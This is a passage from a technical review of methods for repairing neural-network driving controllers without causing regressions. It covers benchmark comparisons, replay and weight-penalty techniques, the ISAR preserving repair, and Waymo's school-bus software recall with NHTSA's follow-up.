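Suppose two tests fail with severities of 0.6 and 0.2, and every test uses both rules A and B at some point. Rule A was in use when the first test failed, and rule B when the second did. Rule A's suspicion is (0.6 / 0.8) / (1 + 1) = 0.375, and rule B's is 0.125. The ordinary formula would give both rules 0.5.

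Running one system's nine tests took 20 minutes, and running the other's seven took 30. Because a large population would have taken too long to test, ARIEL creates one candidate repair at a time by changing a threshold or comparison, or by moving a rule up or down the list. It keeps an archive of partial repairs, so a candidate that fixes one failure can later gain a fix for another.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the program 20 times on each system, and every run ended with all tests passing. This took an average of five hours on the first system and 11 on the second, enough time to run the full test suite about 15 and 22 times. ContrRep, by comparison, tries 2,500 candidates. A conventional genetic search with a population of ten completed at most two generations in 16 hours and never fixed all the failures. Random search with several changes per candidate fixed all of them in 12 of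 20 runs on the first system and five of 20 on the second.

As with ContrRep, the researchers used the same tests to guide the search and evaluate the result, and there were only nine. But engineers can read these repairs and look for mistakes that the tests miss. The partner company's lead engineers understood the repairs and considered them valid. Asked earlier to fix the same failures by hand, these engineers had nearly always proposed adding a rule for each one. They agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, because a growing list is hard to maintain and new rules can introduce new faults. ARIEL never adds rules, so when a failure is caused by a missing rule, engineers still have to write it themselves.

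## Which kind of repair does best in side-by-side tests?

Researchers usually test their own repair methods on networks and failures they chose themselves, and the methods often do worse when other people test them. Arachne did much better in Sohn's experiments than in Tokui's, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's weight patches did much more damage when Fu and Li tested them. A fair ranking needs many methods run on the same networks with the same data. You et al. did this for image classifiers. No one appears to have published as broad a comparison for driving networks, although two smaller ones from November 2026 help show how far the classifier results apply to vehicles.

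### Sixteen methods under one protocol

You's team collected 36 published methods. They dropped one because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them to new data. They sorted the remaining 16 by how much of the network each one is meant to change.

Six methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model and differ mainly in how they choose or generate the training data. Two others, REASSURE and 3M-DNN, work on layers. REASSURE adds patch networks, while 3M-DNN uses a verifier to look for the smallest sufficient change. The other eight, including Arachne, NeuRecover and DistrRep, adjust selected neurons or their weights.

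The team tried each method on five classifiers. The smallest has eight layers and classifies handwritten MNIST digits. The largest has 249 layers and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Before repair, the classifiers misclassified between 2.1 and 34.5 per cent of their test images.

In some earlier experiments, researchers used part of the test data for repair or picked the best repaired version by its test score. Both practices make a method look better than it is. You's team split the original test images in two, using one half for repair and the other only for the final test. They chose among repaired versions with a separate validation set and ran every method three times.

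Of the 80 combinations of 16 methods and five classifiers, 17 produced no usable repair. In five of these, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent. In two, the program failed, once because it ran out of memory. In the other ten, the method did not suit the network or the dataset. Neither layer method worked on all five classifiers, and seven of the 16 methods produced nothing usable on ImageNet.

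| What the method changes | Usable combinations | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Layer | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The repair rates are shares of the failing images, and the negative flip rates are shares of all test images. Whole-model methods fixed the most failures and were the only group that raised accuracy on average. But success was rare in every group. Methods fixed more than 5 per cent of the failures without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 usable combinations, and ten of those were whole-model repairs.

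The layer group's results are the least informative. They come from only two methods and six combinations, none of them on ImageNet, and they don't include Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. The repair rate is also measured on failing images that the method has never seen, and a provable repair does not guarantee fixes for those. REASSURE guarantees correct outputs in the regions it patches.

### Stronger repairs break more

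Within each group, the methods that changed the network most fixed the most failures and usually caused the most regressions. Apricot, a whole-model method, trains 20 extra models on different parts of the data and uses them to decide how to shift the original weights. On the digit classifier it fixed over 70 per cent of the failures, while FSGMix, which only fine-tunes the network on altered images, fixed about 18 per cent. But Apricot's negative flip rate averaged 2.25 per cent across all datasets, compared with 0.48 per cent for DeepRepair, another fine-tuning method.

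The neuron methods show the same pattern. I-REPAIR trains the suspect weights instead of searching for new values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it fixed 19.6 per cent of the failures, nearly three times as many as NeuRecover. But it introduced new errors on 7.4 per cent of all test images, so accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points overall. Arachne's negative flip rate averaged 0.48 per cent. GenMuNN, which mutates weights at random within strict limits, caused almost no regressions, but it fixed nothing on four of the five classifiers.

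Another whole-model method, Editable Training, fixed 36.49 per cent of one classifier's failures but made it misclassify 12.39 per cent of all test images that it had previously got right. These figures evidently come from CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some pictures have no colour, because the method caused few regressions on the only other dataset where it worked. The original classifier got about 34 per cent of these images wrong, so the fixes and regressions each affected about 12 per cent of all images, and accuracy barely changed.

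Results were worse on larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70 per cent on the digit classifier to 2.62 per cent on a 69-layer network, and on ImageNet it damaged the classifier too badly to count as a repair. Arachne fixed just 0.34 per cent of the ImageNet failures. This matters for cars because *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists Arachne and an adaptive version of it as examples of network repair for autonomous driving. FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, which fine-tune or retrain on selected or altered images, did better on ImageNet without lowering accuracy. However, each network in the study had its own dataset, so the effect of network size cannot be separated from that of task difficulty.

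Run times varied from seconds to weeks on a machine with two graphics cards.

| Method | What it changes | Digit classifier | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Whole model | 13 h 46 min | No usable repair |
| FSGMix | Whole model | 9 min | 25 h 32 min |
| HUDD | Whole model | 1 min | 12 h 6 min |
| REASSURE | Layer | 13 s | No usable repair |
| Arachne | Selected neurons | 1 min | 7 h 41 min |
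| I-REPAIR | Selected neurons | 17 min | 144 h 30 min |

The longest run was Editable Training on CIFAR-10S, which took 323 hours. Repairing only selected neurons doesn't necessarily save time. I-REPAIR does this and took six days on ImageNet.

A repair can also improve accuracy on clean images while making a classifier less robust. HUDD, which picks representative failures and retrains on similar cases, improved accuracy more than most methods, but on every dataset it made the classifiers easier to fool with slightly altered images. You's team suspects that the classifiers overfitted to the small number of failing samples.

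No method ranked in the top group on every measure. The best choice may also depend on the fault, because Apricot and HybridRepair, another whole-model method, fixed largely different sets of images.

### How often must a model fail for repair to pay?

A repair pays only if the share of cases failing beforehand is greater than the negative flip rate divided by the repair rate. For the whole-model averages, this is

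1.94% / 14.82% = 13.1%

At these rates, repair improves a model that fails in more than about 13 per cent of cases and worsens one that fails less often. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 16 per cent for the layer methods and 23 per cent for the neuron methods.

These thresholds are only calculations from averages across very different networks, and a good repair can have a much lower one. Apricot fixed about 74 per cent of the digit classifier's failures and broke 0.39 per cent of all images, so its threshold was about 0.5 per cent. The classifier's failure rate of 2.1 per cent was above that, and the repair did improve it.

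A vehicle fit for public roads has to fail far less often than any of these classifiers. At the same repair rate, a controller that fails in one test scenario in 1,000 would break even only if regressions were about 130 times rarer than the whole-model average. They may well be rarer in a model that seldom fails, since fewer of its correct decisions are likely to be borderline, but You's experiments can't show how much rarer.

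The calculation also counts every case equally. Engineers might reasonably accept several needless stops in exchange for one collision avoided.

### Do the results carry over to vehicles?

*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that retraining on failures needs correct labels and that provable repair methods handle only requirements on the network's output. Both limits make classifier repair hard to use on controllers.

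A regression rate for single outputs is also a poor guide to how many runs will fail. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 200 in a 20-second run. If a repair spoiled 1 per cent of decisions at random, about 87 per cent of such runs would contain at least one bad decision. Most of those runs might still end safely, because the controller can correct itself a tenth of a second later, but a few bad decisions in a row at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

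Oksanen's tractor experiment directly compares reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy on a controller, though a tiny one. The network had been trained for a tractor with faster steering, and on the new tractor it failed on 352 of 512 simulated test paths. Further training by reinforcement learning removed all the failures and left an average error of 2.8 centimetres. After repair by the evolution strategy, which used 1,000 evaluations of 64 paths each, the network still failed on one to nine paths, depending on the run.

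The search had plenty of simulation. Its 1,000 evaluations could take up to 44 days of simulated driving, while one training run used about 12 days. Oksanen picked the best of several training runs, so the totals are closer than this. The language models used at most 25 evaluations each. GPT-6 Astra's edited network had no failures and an average error of 7.8 centimetres, and Claude Fable 5.1's rewritten network failed on one path. When Fable had to repair the network without simulation, only two of ten attempts worked.

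In this experiment, as in You's, training beat search. The fault was unusually favourable to repair because the old controller failed on more than two-thirds of the paths, so there was little good behaviour for a repair to break.

### Updating two driving planners

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of updating two planners, PlanTF (about two million weights) and Diffusion Planner (about six million), in closed-loop simulation. Both planners receive lists of nearby road users and map features, not camera images. Li's team trained each planner on seven groups of recorded human driving, one after another, and then compared it with the original.

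The tests compared four kinds of update. One changed all the weights, and another trained only small adapters. The other two also trained adapters but added protection against forgetting, one by replaying examples from earlier groups and the other by blocking changes that would affect what the adapters had learned from those groups (gradient projection).

The main test had 56 scenarios of 20 seconds each. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area, travel in the right direction and make a minimum amount of progress. The original PlanTF passed 32 scenarios, and the original Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many scenarios each updated planner gained or lost compared with the original.

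| Update | PlanTF: gained | PlanTF: lost | Diffusion Planner: gained | Diffusion Planner: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 | 19 | 3 | 14 |
| Adapters only | 4 | 12 | 2 | 28 |
| Adapters with replay | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Updating all of PlanTF's weights gives a repair rate of 4 in 24, or 17 per cent, close to the whole-model average for classifiers. But the negative flip rate is 19 in 56, or 34 per cent, many times the classifiers' average. PlanTF originally failed in 43 per cent of scenarios, which left far more room for improvement than the 13 per cent threshold requires, but every update made it worse.

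In the 24 runs of the main comparison, no update measurably improved on the original planner. The two protected updates to Diffusion Planner gained one or two scenarios overall, too few to count as an improvement. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, they scored 0.820 and 0.829, compared with 0.851 for the original. Training on all seven groups at once avoided much of the damage but did not beat the original planners' driving scores either.

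The ranking of the methods also depended on the order of the training data. One group, labelled "stationary", ruined Diffusion Planner's driving when adapters were trained on it without protection, and that group came last in the runs shown in the table. When Li and colleagues reversed the order, later training undid most of the damage, and the adapters lost only four scenarios, compared with eight when all weights were updated. A team that tried only one order could have concluded that adapters were much safer than full fine-tuning, or much worse.

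The new data in these updates showed ordinary human driving and had not been selected to correct the planners' failures, so the updates were not repairs in the usual sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the damage further training can do than of how well targeted training works. Luo's pedestrian scenarios did target a known failure and produced large closed-loop gains in much bigger planners, but Luo's team did not compare retraining with weight patches or search.

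Other driving studies compare only repairs of the same kind. *ADReFT* (2025), for example, tests a program that corrects driving decisions as the car moves. It compares this program with a rule-based one and with random corrections. None of the three changes the network's weights.

### Why engineers still retrain

According to You's team, who cite practitioner interviews from an earlier study, You and Wang's *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, industry has not adopted these specialised repair methods. Practitioners said this was because they did not trust results obtained on different datasets with inconsistent procedures, and because they feared that a repair would improve correctness but worsen something else, such as robustness or compatibility with the previous version. The results on classifiers suggest that both worries are justified.

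Engineers' methods can be simple. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), one participant describes debugging by hand and by studying loss curves, which plot a network's error during training. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that fixing a network usually means retraining it. To look for a repair without regressions, the researchers ran a simplified NeuRecover on a company's classifier of car images, ten times at each of 66 settings.

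Retraining also has drawbacks. *PRUNE* (2025), which uses repair techniques to make networks forget training data, lists expense and randomness among them. In tests by You's team, Editable Training's results also varied the most between repetitions. The evidence still favours some form of fine-tuning for a large driving model, because only fine-tuning methods have both repaired known failures in large planners and done reasonably well against rivals on a large classifier. Weight patches suit small controllers with precise requirements, and a shield can limit the harm while engineers work on the fault.

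The table below summarises the families of repair methods. The rates come from different tests, so only those from You and colleagues can be compared with one another, and even these cover different sets of networks.

| Family | Data needed | Computing | Scale reached | Repair rate | Regressions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and fine-tuning | Failing cases with correct behaviour or a score, plus ordinary driving | 1 minute to 323 hours on You's classifiers | Planners with two to three billion weights | 14.82% on average (You) | 1.94% on average (You) | None |
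| Weight patch | Failing inputs and a precise requirement | Seconds to hours | Provable repair of a classifier with 727,626 weights | All the given inputs if a solution exists; 5.99% of new failures (You, layer methods) | 0.94% on average (You, layer methods) | Yes, for the stated inputs |
| Search-based repair | Tests that a program can run and score | 250,000 simulated runs for a small cruise controller | A 249-layer classifier, with almost no effect | 7.32% on average (You, all neuron methods); 0.34% for Arachne on ImageNet | 1.72% on average (You, all neuron methods); 0.48% for Arachne | None |
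| Adapter | Much the same as fine-tuning | As many training steps as full fine-tuning in Li's test, but under 2% of the weights | Models with about three billion weights | 23–37% of failing degraded images (Fang) | 1 to 28 of 56 scenarios lost (Li) | None, but developers can remove it |
| Shield | Driving rules or a trusted backup controller | Runs throughout the drive | A planner using cameras, lidar and radar | Success on unfamiliar scenes 81.3%, against 70.7% without it (Patiño Idarraga) | Success on familiar scenes down one point (Patiño Idarraga) | Only as good as its rules, its sensors and its backup |

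## How can a repair be kept from breaking what already worked?

All of a network's behaviour comes from the same weights, so a change that fixes one situation alters the output in others. In a moving car, even a small alteration adds up. Suppose a repair makes a car travelling at 20 metres per second turn 0.01 radians per second (about half a degree per second) more than before. If nothing corrects this, then after three seconds the car is

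½ × 20 × 0.01 × 3² = 0.9 metres

to the side of its old path, which can be enough to cross a lane marking. The controller normally detects the drift and steers back, but in a tight situation it may not have time.

Some tasks leave very little room for error. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. At every step, the simulator computes

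new speed = speed + 0.0015 × throttle − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The throttle runs from −1 to 1, so the engine can add at most 0.0015 to the car's speed per step, while the slope can take away up to 0.0025. The car therefore has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gather speed. If a repair makes it turn round slightly too soon, it can stop just short of the top and roll back down.

Training only on failures makes regressions more likely. Lu and colleagues retrained an underwater vehicle's controller by reinforcement learning, always starting it from positions where it had failed. After retraining, the controller could no longer be proved safe from the starting positions farthest from those failures.

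### Replaying old cases

The most common method is to mix old cases into the new training data. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, did this while repairing a planner over five rounds. The planner receives lists of road users and map features and picks one of 4,096 ready-made paths. In each round, it drove through simulated scenarios, and a program then examined moments such as the four seconds before each crash and looked for a better path. The program discarded moments when no path could have helped.

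From the second round on, training minimised a sum of four terms:

total error = error on new corrections + error on old corrections + 0.25 × drift + 0.25 × error on human driving

Drift measures how far the planner's preferences among paths have moved from those stored with each old case. The memory holds only 4,096 cases, so the program divides the space roughly evenly among kinds of scene and failure to keep one common kind of failure from filling it. Within each kind, it keeps the cases that are hardest to learn or most dangerous.

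Gong's team tested the planner on 272 hard scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving with a closed-loop simulator. Its average score rose from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100. When the planner trained only on each round's new corrections, its score reached 79.5 after four rounds, then fell to 76.2 in the fifth.

The planner was trained and scored on the same 272 scenarios, so these figures don't show how it would handle new ones. Training only on recordings of human driving in those scenarios raised the score by just 0.1 points, so memorising the recordings does not explain the gain. The repair also raised the score from 65.3 to 78.4 in tests where the other cars reacted to the planner, which they had not done in training. But these scores are averages, which can hide scenarios where the repair made the driving worse.

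Replay is not always enough, as PlanTF's losses in the tests by Li's team showed. Large pretrained models may need less of it. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), replaying about 2 per cent of the old data often prevented all forgetting in robot-manipulation tasks, while small models trained from scratch forgot more. But pretraining alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when such models learned a series of real-world tasks by plain fine-tuning, though well-configured replay preserved the old skills. Both studies tested robots that handle objects, and neither tested vehicles.

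### Penalising changes to important weights

Developers can also make it costly for training to change the weights that old behaviour depends on:

total error = error on new cases + strength × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

Elastic weight consolidation, which Liu's team compared with R2SE, penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. It estimates a weight's importance from how strongly the network's output on old cases responds to changes in it. Suppose that a failure disappears if two weights fall by a total of 1, and that their importances are 100 and 1. The repair with the smallest penalty lowers the important weight by about 0.01 and the other by about 0.99.

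This works well only if changing unimportant weights can fix the failure. The importance estimates also describe small changes in single outputs, so they can miss effects that build up over a whole run. Lu and colleagues similarly point out that keeping the total change in the weights small does not guarantee that a repair preserves correct behaviour.

### Combining the old and new outputs

Another option is to keep the old model and combine its output with a new one's. Simple averaging is dangerous. If one model would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average path leads straight into it. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use a gate instead:

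path = original path + gate × correction

When the gate is 0, the car follows the original path exactly, and when it is 1, the correction applies in full. Two learned estimates control the gate. The first measures whether the original planner would stay safe if left alone, and the second measures whether a correction could return the car to a state the original planner can handle. The gate opens when the first estimate is below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It closes when the first estimate exceeds 0.9.

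In one test scenario, the original planner slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle that entered its path from the side. The repaired planner opened the gate three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds. The corrections made the car speed up and shift left, and it passed the other vehicle with 0.53 metres to spare. Training counted only collisions and leaving the drivable area as failures, so it did not directly discourage speeding up towards a red light.

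Guan and Li tested the method in closed-loop simulation on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios and compared it with reinforcement learning that changed all the weights.

| Result | Gated correction | Reinforcement learning on all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios fixed, of 244 | 117 | 111 |
| Safe scenarios broken, of 1,464 | 13 | 593 |
| Unsafe scenarios after the repair, of 1,708 | 140 | 726 |

The two methods fixed almost the same number of scenarios, but reinforcement learning broke about 45 times as many. Reinforcement learning was a weak baseline because it trained only on scenarios where the original planner had failed and had no replay to protect the rest. The experiment shows how much damage unprotected retraining can do, but not whether a gate works better than replay.

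The reported 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents doesn't count the 13 new failures. With those included, the reduction is 43 per cent. Guan and Li prove that a car with this gate stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a state from which it can recover. But they assume perfect estimates, and in practice the estimates come from networks trained on simulated runs of limited length.

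The gate opened in about 85 of the scenarios that were already safe, and the correction made 13 of those (15 per cent) unsafe. If the shares of fixed and broken scenarios stayed the same, the repair would fix more scenarios than it broke for any planner that fails in more than about 1.8 per cent of scenarios. This planner failed in 14 per cent, but one ready for the road would have to fail in less than 1.8 per cent.

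### Rejecting any change that breaks a protected case

All these methods make regressions rarer, but none rules them out. A stricter approach is to reject every candidate repair that breaks a protected case. Santa Cruz and colleagues protected a set of safe states this way for one special network architecture. Lu and colleagues do it for ordinary small networks and call the task Repair with Preservation. Their rule is that every region (a small range of starting states) proven safe before the repair must still be provably safe afterward. A solution always exists, because the unrepaired controller satisfies the rule.

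Their algorithm is incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR). One test used the underwater vehicle, which must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its controller takes one heading measurement and one distance measurement and outputs a turning angle. The vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres away, at a heading of 10 to 30 degrees. Steps of 0.1 metres and 1 degree divide these starting states into 100 × 20 = 2,000 regions. Mountain car has 900 regions of position and speed.

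A program called Verisig then tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every point in a region. Its proofs are reliable, but it sometimes fails to prove that a safe region is safe. ISAR therefore also simulates the controller from 100 random starting states in each region. Regions with a proof become protected, and regions with at least one failing run go on the repair list. Regions with neither are not protected.

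The repair begins with the failing region that has the highest average robustness score. The program adds a little random noise to all the weights and rates the result:

rating = average robustness in the failing region + λ × average of log(robustness) in the protected regions

The logarithm acts as a barrier around the protected regions because the penalty for losing robustness grows as runs approach failure. With λ set to 1, as in the experiments, lowering the robustness of all protected runs from 2 to 1.9 adds a penalty of 0.05 points, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.69. A run that fails counts as −1,000, since negative numbers have no logarithm.

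Simulated annealing keeps every candidate with a better rating and sometimes keeps a worse one, so that the search can escape from a dead end. If Δ is the new rating minus the old one, the chance of keeping a worse candidate is

probability = exp(Δ / T)

where T, the temperature, starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent per step. For Δ = −0.5, the chance is 61 per cent at the start and about 0.15 per cent after 50 steps. The published formula has a minus sign in front of Δ, which suits a search for the lowest rating. Here it would give a "probability" of 1.65, and the search would accept every worse candidate.

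The program still discards a candidate that passes this check, however good its rating, if any sampled run from a protected region now fails. When a failing region passes on all 100 samples, the program adds it to the protected regions and moves on to the next failing one. Verisig is too slow to run during the search, so it rechecks every region only at the end. A protected region could therefore in principle pass all its samples and still lose its proof, but this did not happen in either test.

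### What ISAR preserved and repaired

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the number of regions of each kind.

| Regions | Underwater vehicle, before | After | Mountain car, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved to succeed | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| No proof, no failure found | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| At least one failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

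ISAR lost none of the verified regions. It repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions for the underwater vehicle (81.4 per cent) and 123 of 523 for mountain car (23.5 per cent).

For the underwater vehicle, the only evidence for most repairs is that 100 sampled runs succeeded. The number of regions with a proof rose by 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repairs have no proof.

Regions without a proof can also get worse. On mountain car, 400 of the original failing regions still failed after repair, but the final count of failing regions was 410. The extra ten must come from the 11 regions that had neither a proof nor a known failure, because no verified region was lost. ISAR's guarantee held, but it covers only what the verifier could prove before the repair.

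Lu's team then compared ISAR with other methods. STLGym, a reinforcement-learning method, uses the robustness score as its reward and was run here with the SAC training algorithm. Two others train the network to imitate a planner that looks ahead using the equations of motion. Zhou and colleagues' method can change all the layers but is designed to keep the network close to the original, while Majd and colleagues' method changed only the last layer. The table shows the results on mountain car.

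| Method | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 23.5% | 0% |
| ISAR without the barrier and the final check | 36.1% | 7.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (STLGym with SAC) | 23.9% | 89.1% |
| Imitation, all layers | 6.7% | About 90% |
| Imitation, last layer only | 4.8% | About 90% |

STLGym repaired about as many regions as ISAR but lost nearly nine in ten of the regions that had already been verified. The two imitation methods trained on just two runs because the look-ahead planner rescued only two of 8,173 failing starts. None of these alternatives to ISAR replayed successful runs. This comparison, like Guan and Li's, shows that unprotected repair is risky but does not show that ISAR is better than other kinds of protection.

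The underwater vehicle's controller was easier to repair. Reinforcement learning with SAC changed almost nothing, but with two other training algorithms it repaired between 69.5 and 81.3 per cent of the failing regions and lost some verified ones. Both imitation methods kept every verified region, though they repaired fewer failing ones than ISAR did.

Lu's team also tested a shield, which took over whenever it predicted that the network's next action would leave no safe way out. The shield didn't change the network's weights, but it still caused failures because its predictions became unreliable over long runs. With the shield, the underwater vehicle failed from 4.9 per cent of the starting states where it had previously succeeded. For mountain car, the figure was 41.8 per cent.

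The mountain-car figure should be treated with some caution because the paper reports 827 successful starts among 9,000 samples, but the 366 verified regions alone should account for 3,660. Its figures for the share of failures the shield fixed also conflict. For the underwater vehicle, the figure is 26.6 per cent in the discussion, but the counts imply 5.3 per cent. Both are well below ISAR's figure.

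### The price of protection

With protection, a repair method fixes fewer failures and takes longer. On mountain car, the unprotected version of ISAR repaired 66 more regions and broke 29. It still left fewer failing regions in total, 363 compared with 410 for the protected version.

On the underwater vehicle, both versions repaired the same 730 regions. Nine regions lost their proofs under the unprotected version, but sampling found no failures in them.

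| Computing time | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with protection | 1,560 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Repair without protection | 27 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Verification, per region | 360 seconds | 1,975 seconds |

The protected repair is slow because it reruns samples from every protected region for each candidate. Verification takes far longer. For the underwater vehicle, one pass over 2,000 regions takes 200 hours of computing, and ISAR needs one pass before the repair and another after it. Lu's team spread the work over 40 processors, which would cut the two passes to about ten hours.

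The team tried replacing simulated annealing with gradient ascent, a simpler search that always moves in the direction that improves the rating fastest. Every step broke at least one protected case, so this version repaired nothing.

### From two inputs to a camera

The repair time can grow with the square of the number of regions, because each failing region may need its own search and each search has to check all the protected regions. Halving the size of the regions in both directions would quadruple their number, and the repair could take up to 16 times as long. For the underwater vehicle, that would be about seven hours instead of 26 minutes. Smaller regions are easier to verify, so engineers have to choose between more proofs and a faster repair.

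Adding inputs is a much bigger problem. With ten intervals per input, going from two inputs to ten raises the number of regions from 100 to ten billion. At 360 seconds per region, one round of verification would take more than 100,000 years of computing. Even a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

Engineers could instead divide up the physical situation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but the verifier would then need a reliable model of the camera images, which proofs for weight patches also need. The search is also unlikely to find improvements in a planner with millions of weights, because it adds random noise to all of them. The two controllers that Lu's team repaired have only about 1,200 and 340 weights.

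Developers of a large planner can still reject any change that breaks a protected case if they use tests instead of proofs. This rule then protects only the scenarios in the test suite, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the suite grows. Suppose each retraining has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking any given scenario, independently of the others. With 1,000 protected scenarios, 63 per cent of retrained versions would break at least one, and with 10,000, nearly all would. Guan and Li's gated planner, which broke 13 of 1,464, would also be rejected. Developers of large planners therefore have to decide which scenarios a repair must never break and how many of the rest it may break.

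## Have software fixes to deployed robotaxi fleets held up?

Safety recalls are the best public evidence of how well repairs work on real roads, and the results are mixed. Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses, but most of the incidents the regulator has counted happened after the update. In June 2026 it updated the fleet to keep out of freeway construction zones, but five months later it had to issue another recall because cars were entering closed freeway lanes. A fix by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, satisfied the regulator. Both companies' cars run on large systems that combine neural networks with other software.

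### How a software recall works

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report gives the number of vehicles and describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. NHTSA acknowledges the report in a letter and gives the recall a number. The manufacturer must then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, according to the agency's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

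Cars don't have to go back to a workshop for a software update. Waymo owns all of its affected vehicles and updates them itself, so it doesn't have to notify owners. It filed the school-bus recall 23 days after finishing the update, but filed the construction-zone recall before the remedy was ready and amended the report later.

NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation to find out whether a defect exists. A recall query comes later and examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Companies have to answer NHTSA's questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA warned Waymo that failing to do so could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per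 day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

### The school-bus fix

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and by mid-September it had deployed the update widely. The new software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

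The fault was therefore a regression. The feature for getting out of the way already existed, but caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed another part of the system.

The first event Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had only one report then, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so it thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

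Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November instead of waiting for its next regular release. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November (TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). The software rollout had only begun that day, so some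 of those cars may still have had the old version.

Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It said the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

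But the incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a later one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus facing it with lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it too, and nobody crashed.

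This was the same failure as in the autumn, but it apparently had a different cause. The car had stopped correctly and asked for help, and it moved off because a person gave the wrong answer. The November fix may have worked as Waymo intended and still left another way for a car to pass a school bus. Testing only whether a known fault is gone would miss this, so engineers also have to check whether the failure still happens for any other reason.

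On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

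### Why a count of incidents is not enough

A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the fix failed. What matters is how often the cars go wrong when they meet a stopped school bus:

failure rate = incidents / encounters with a stopped school bus

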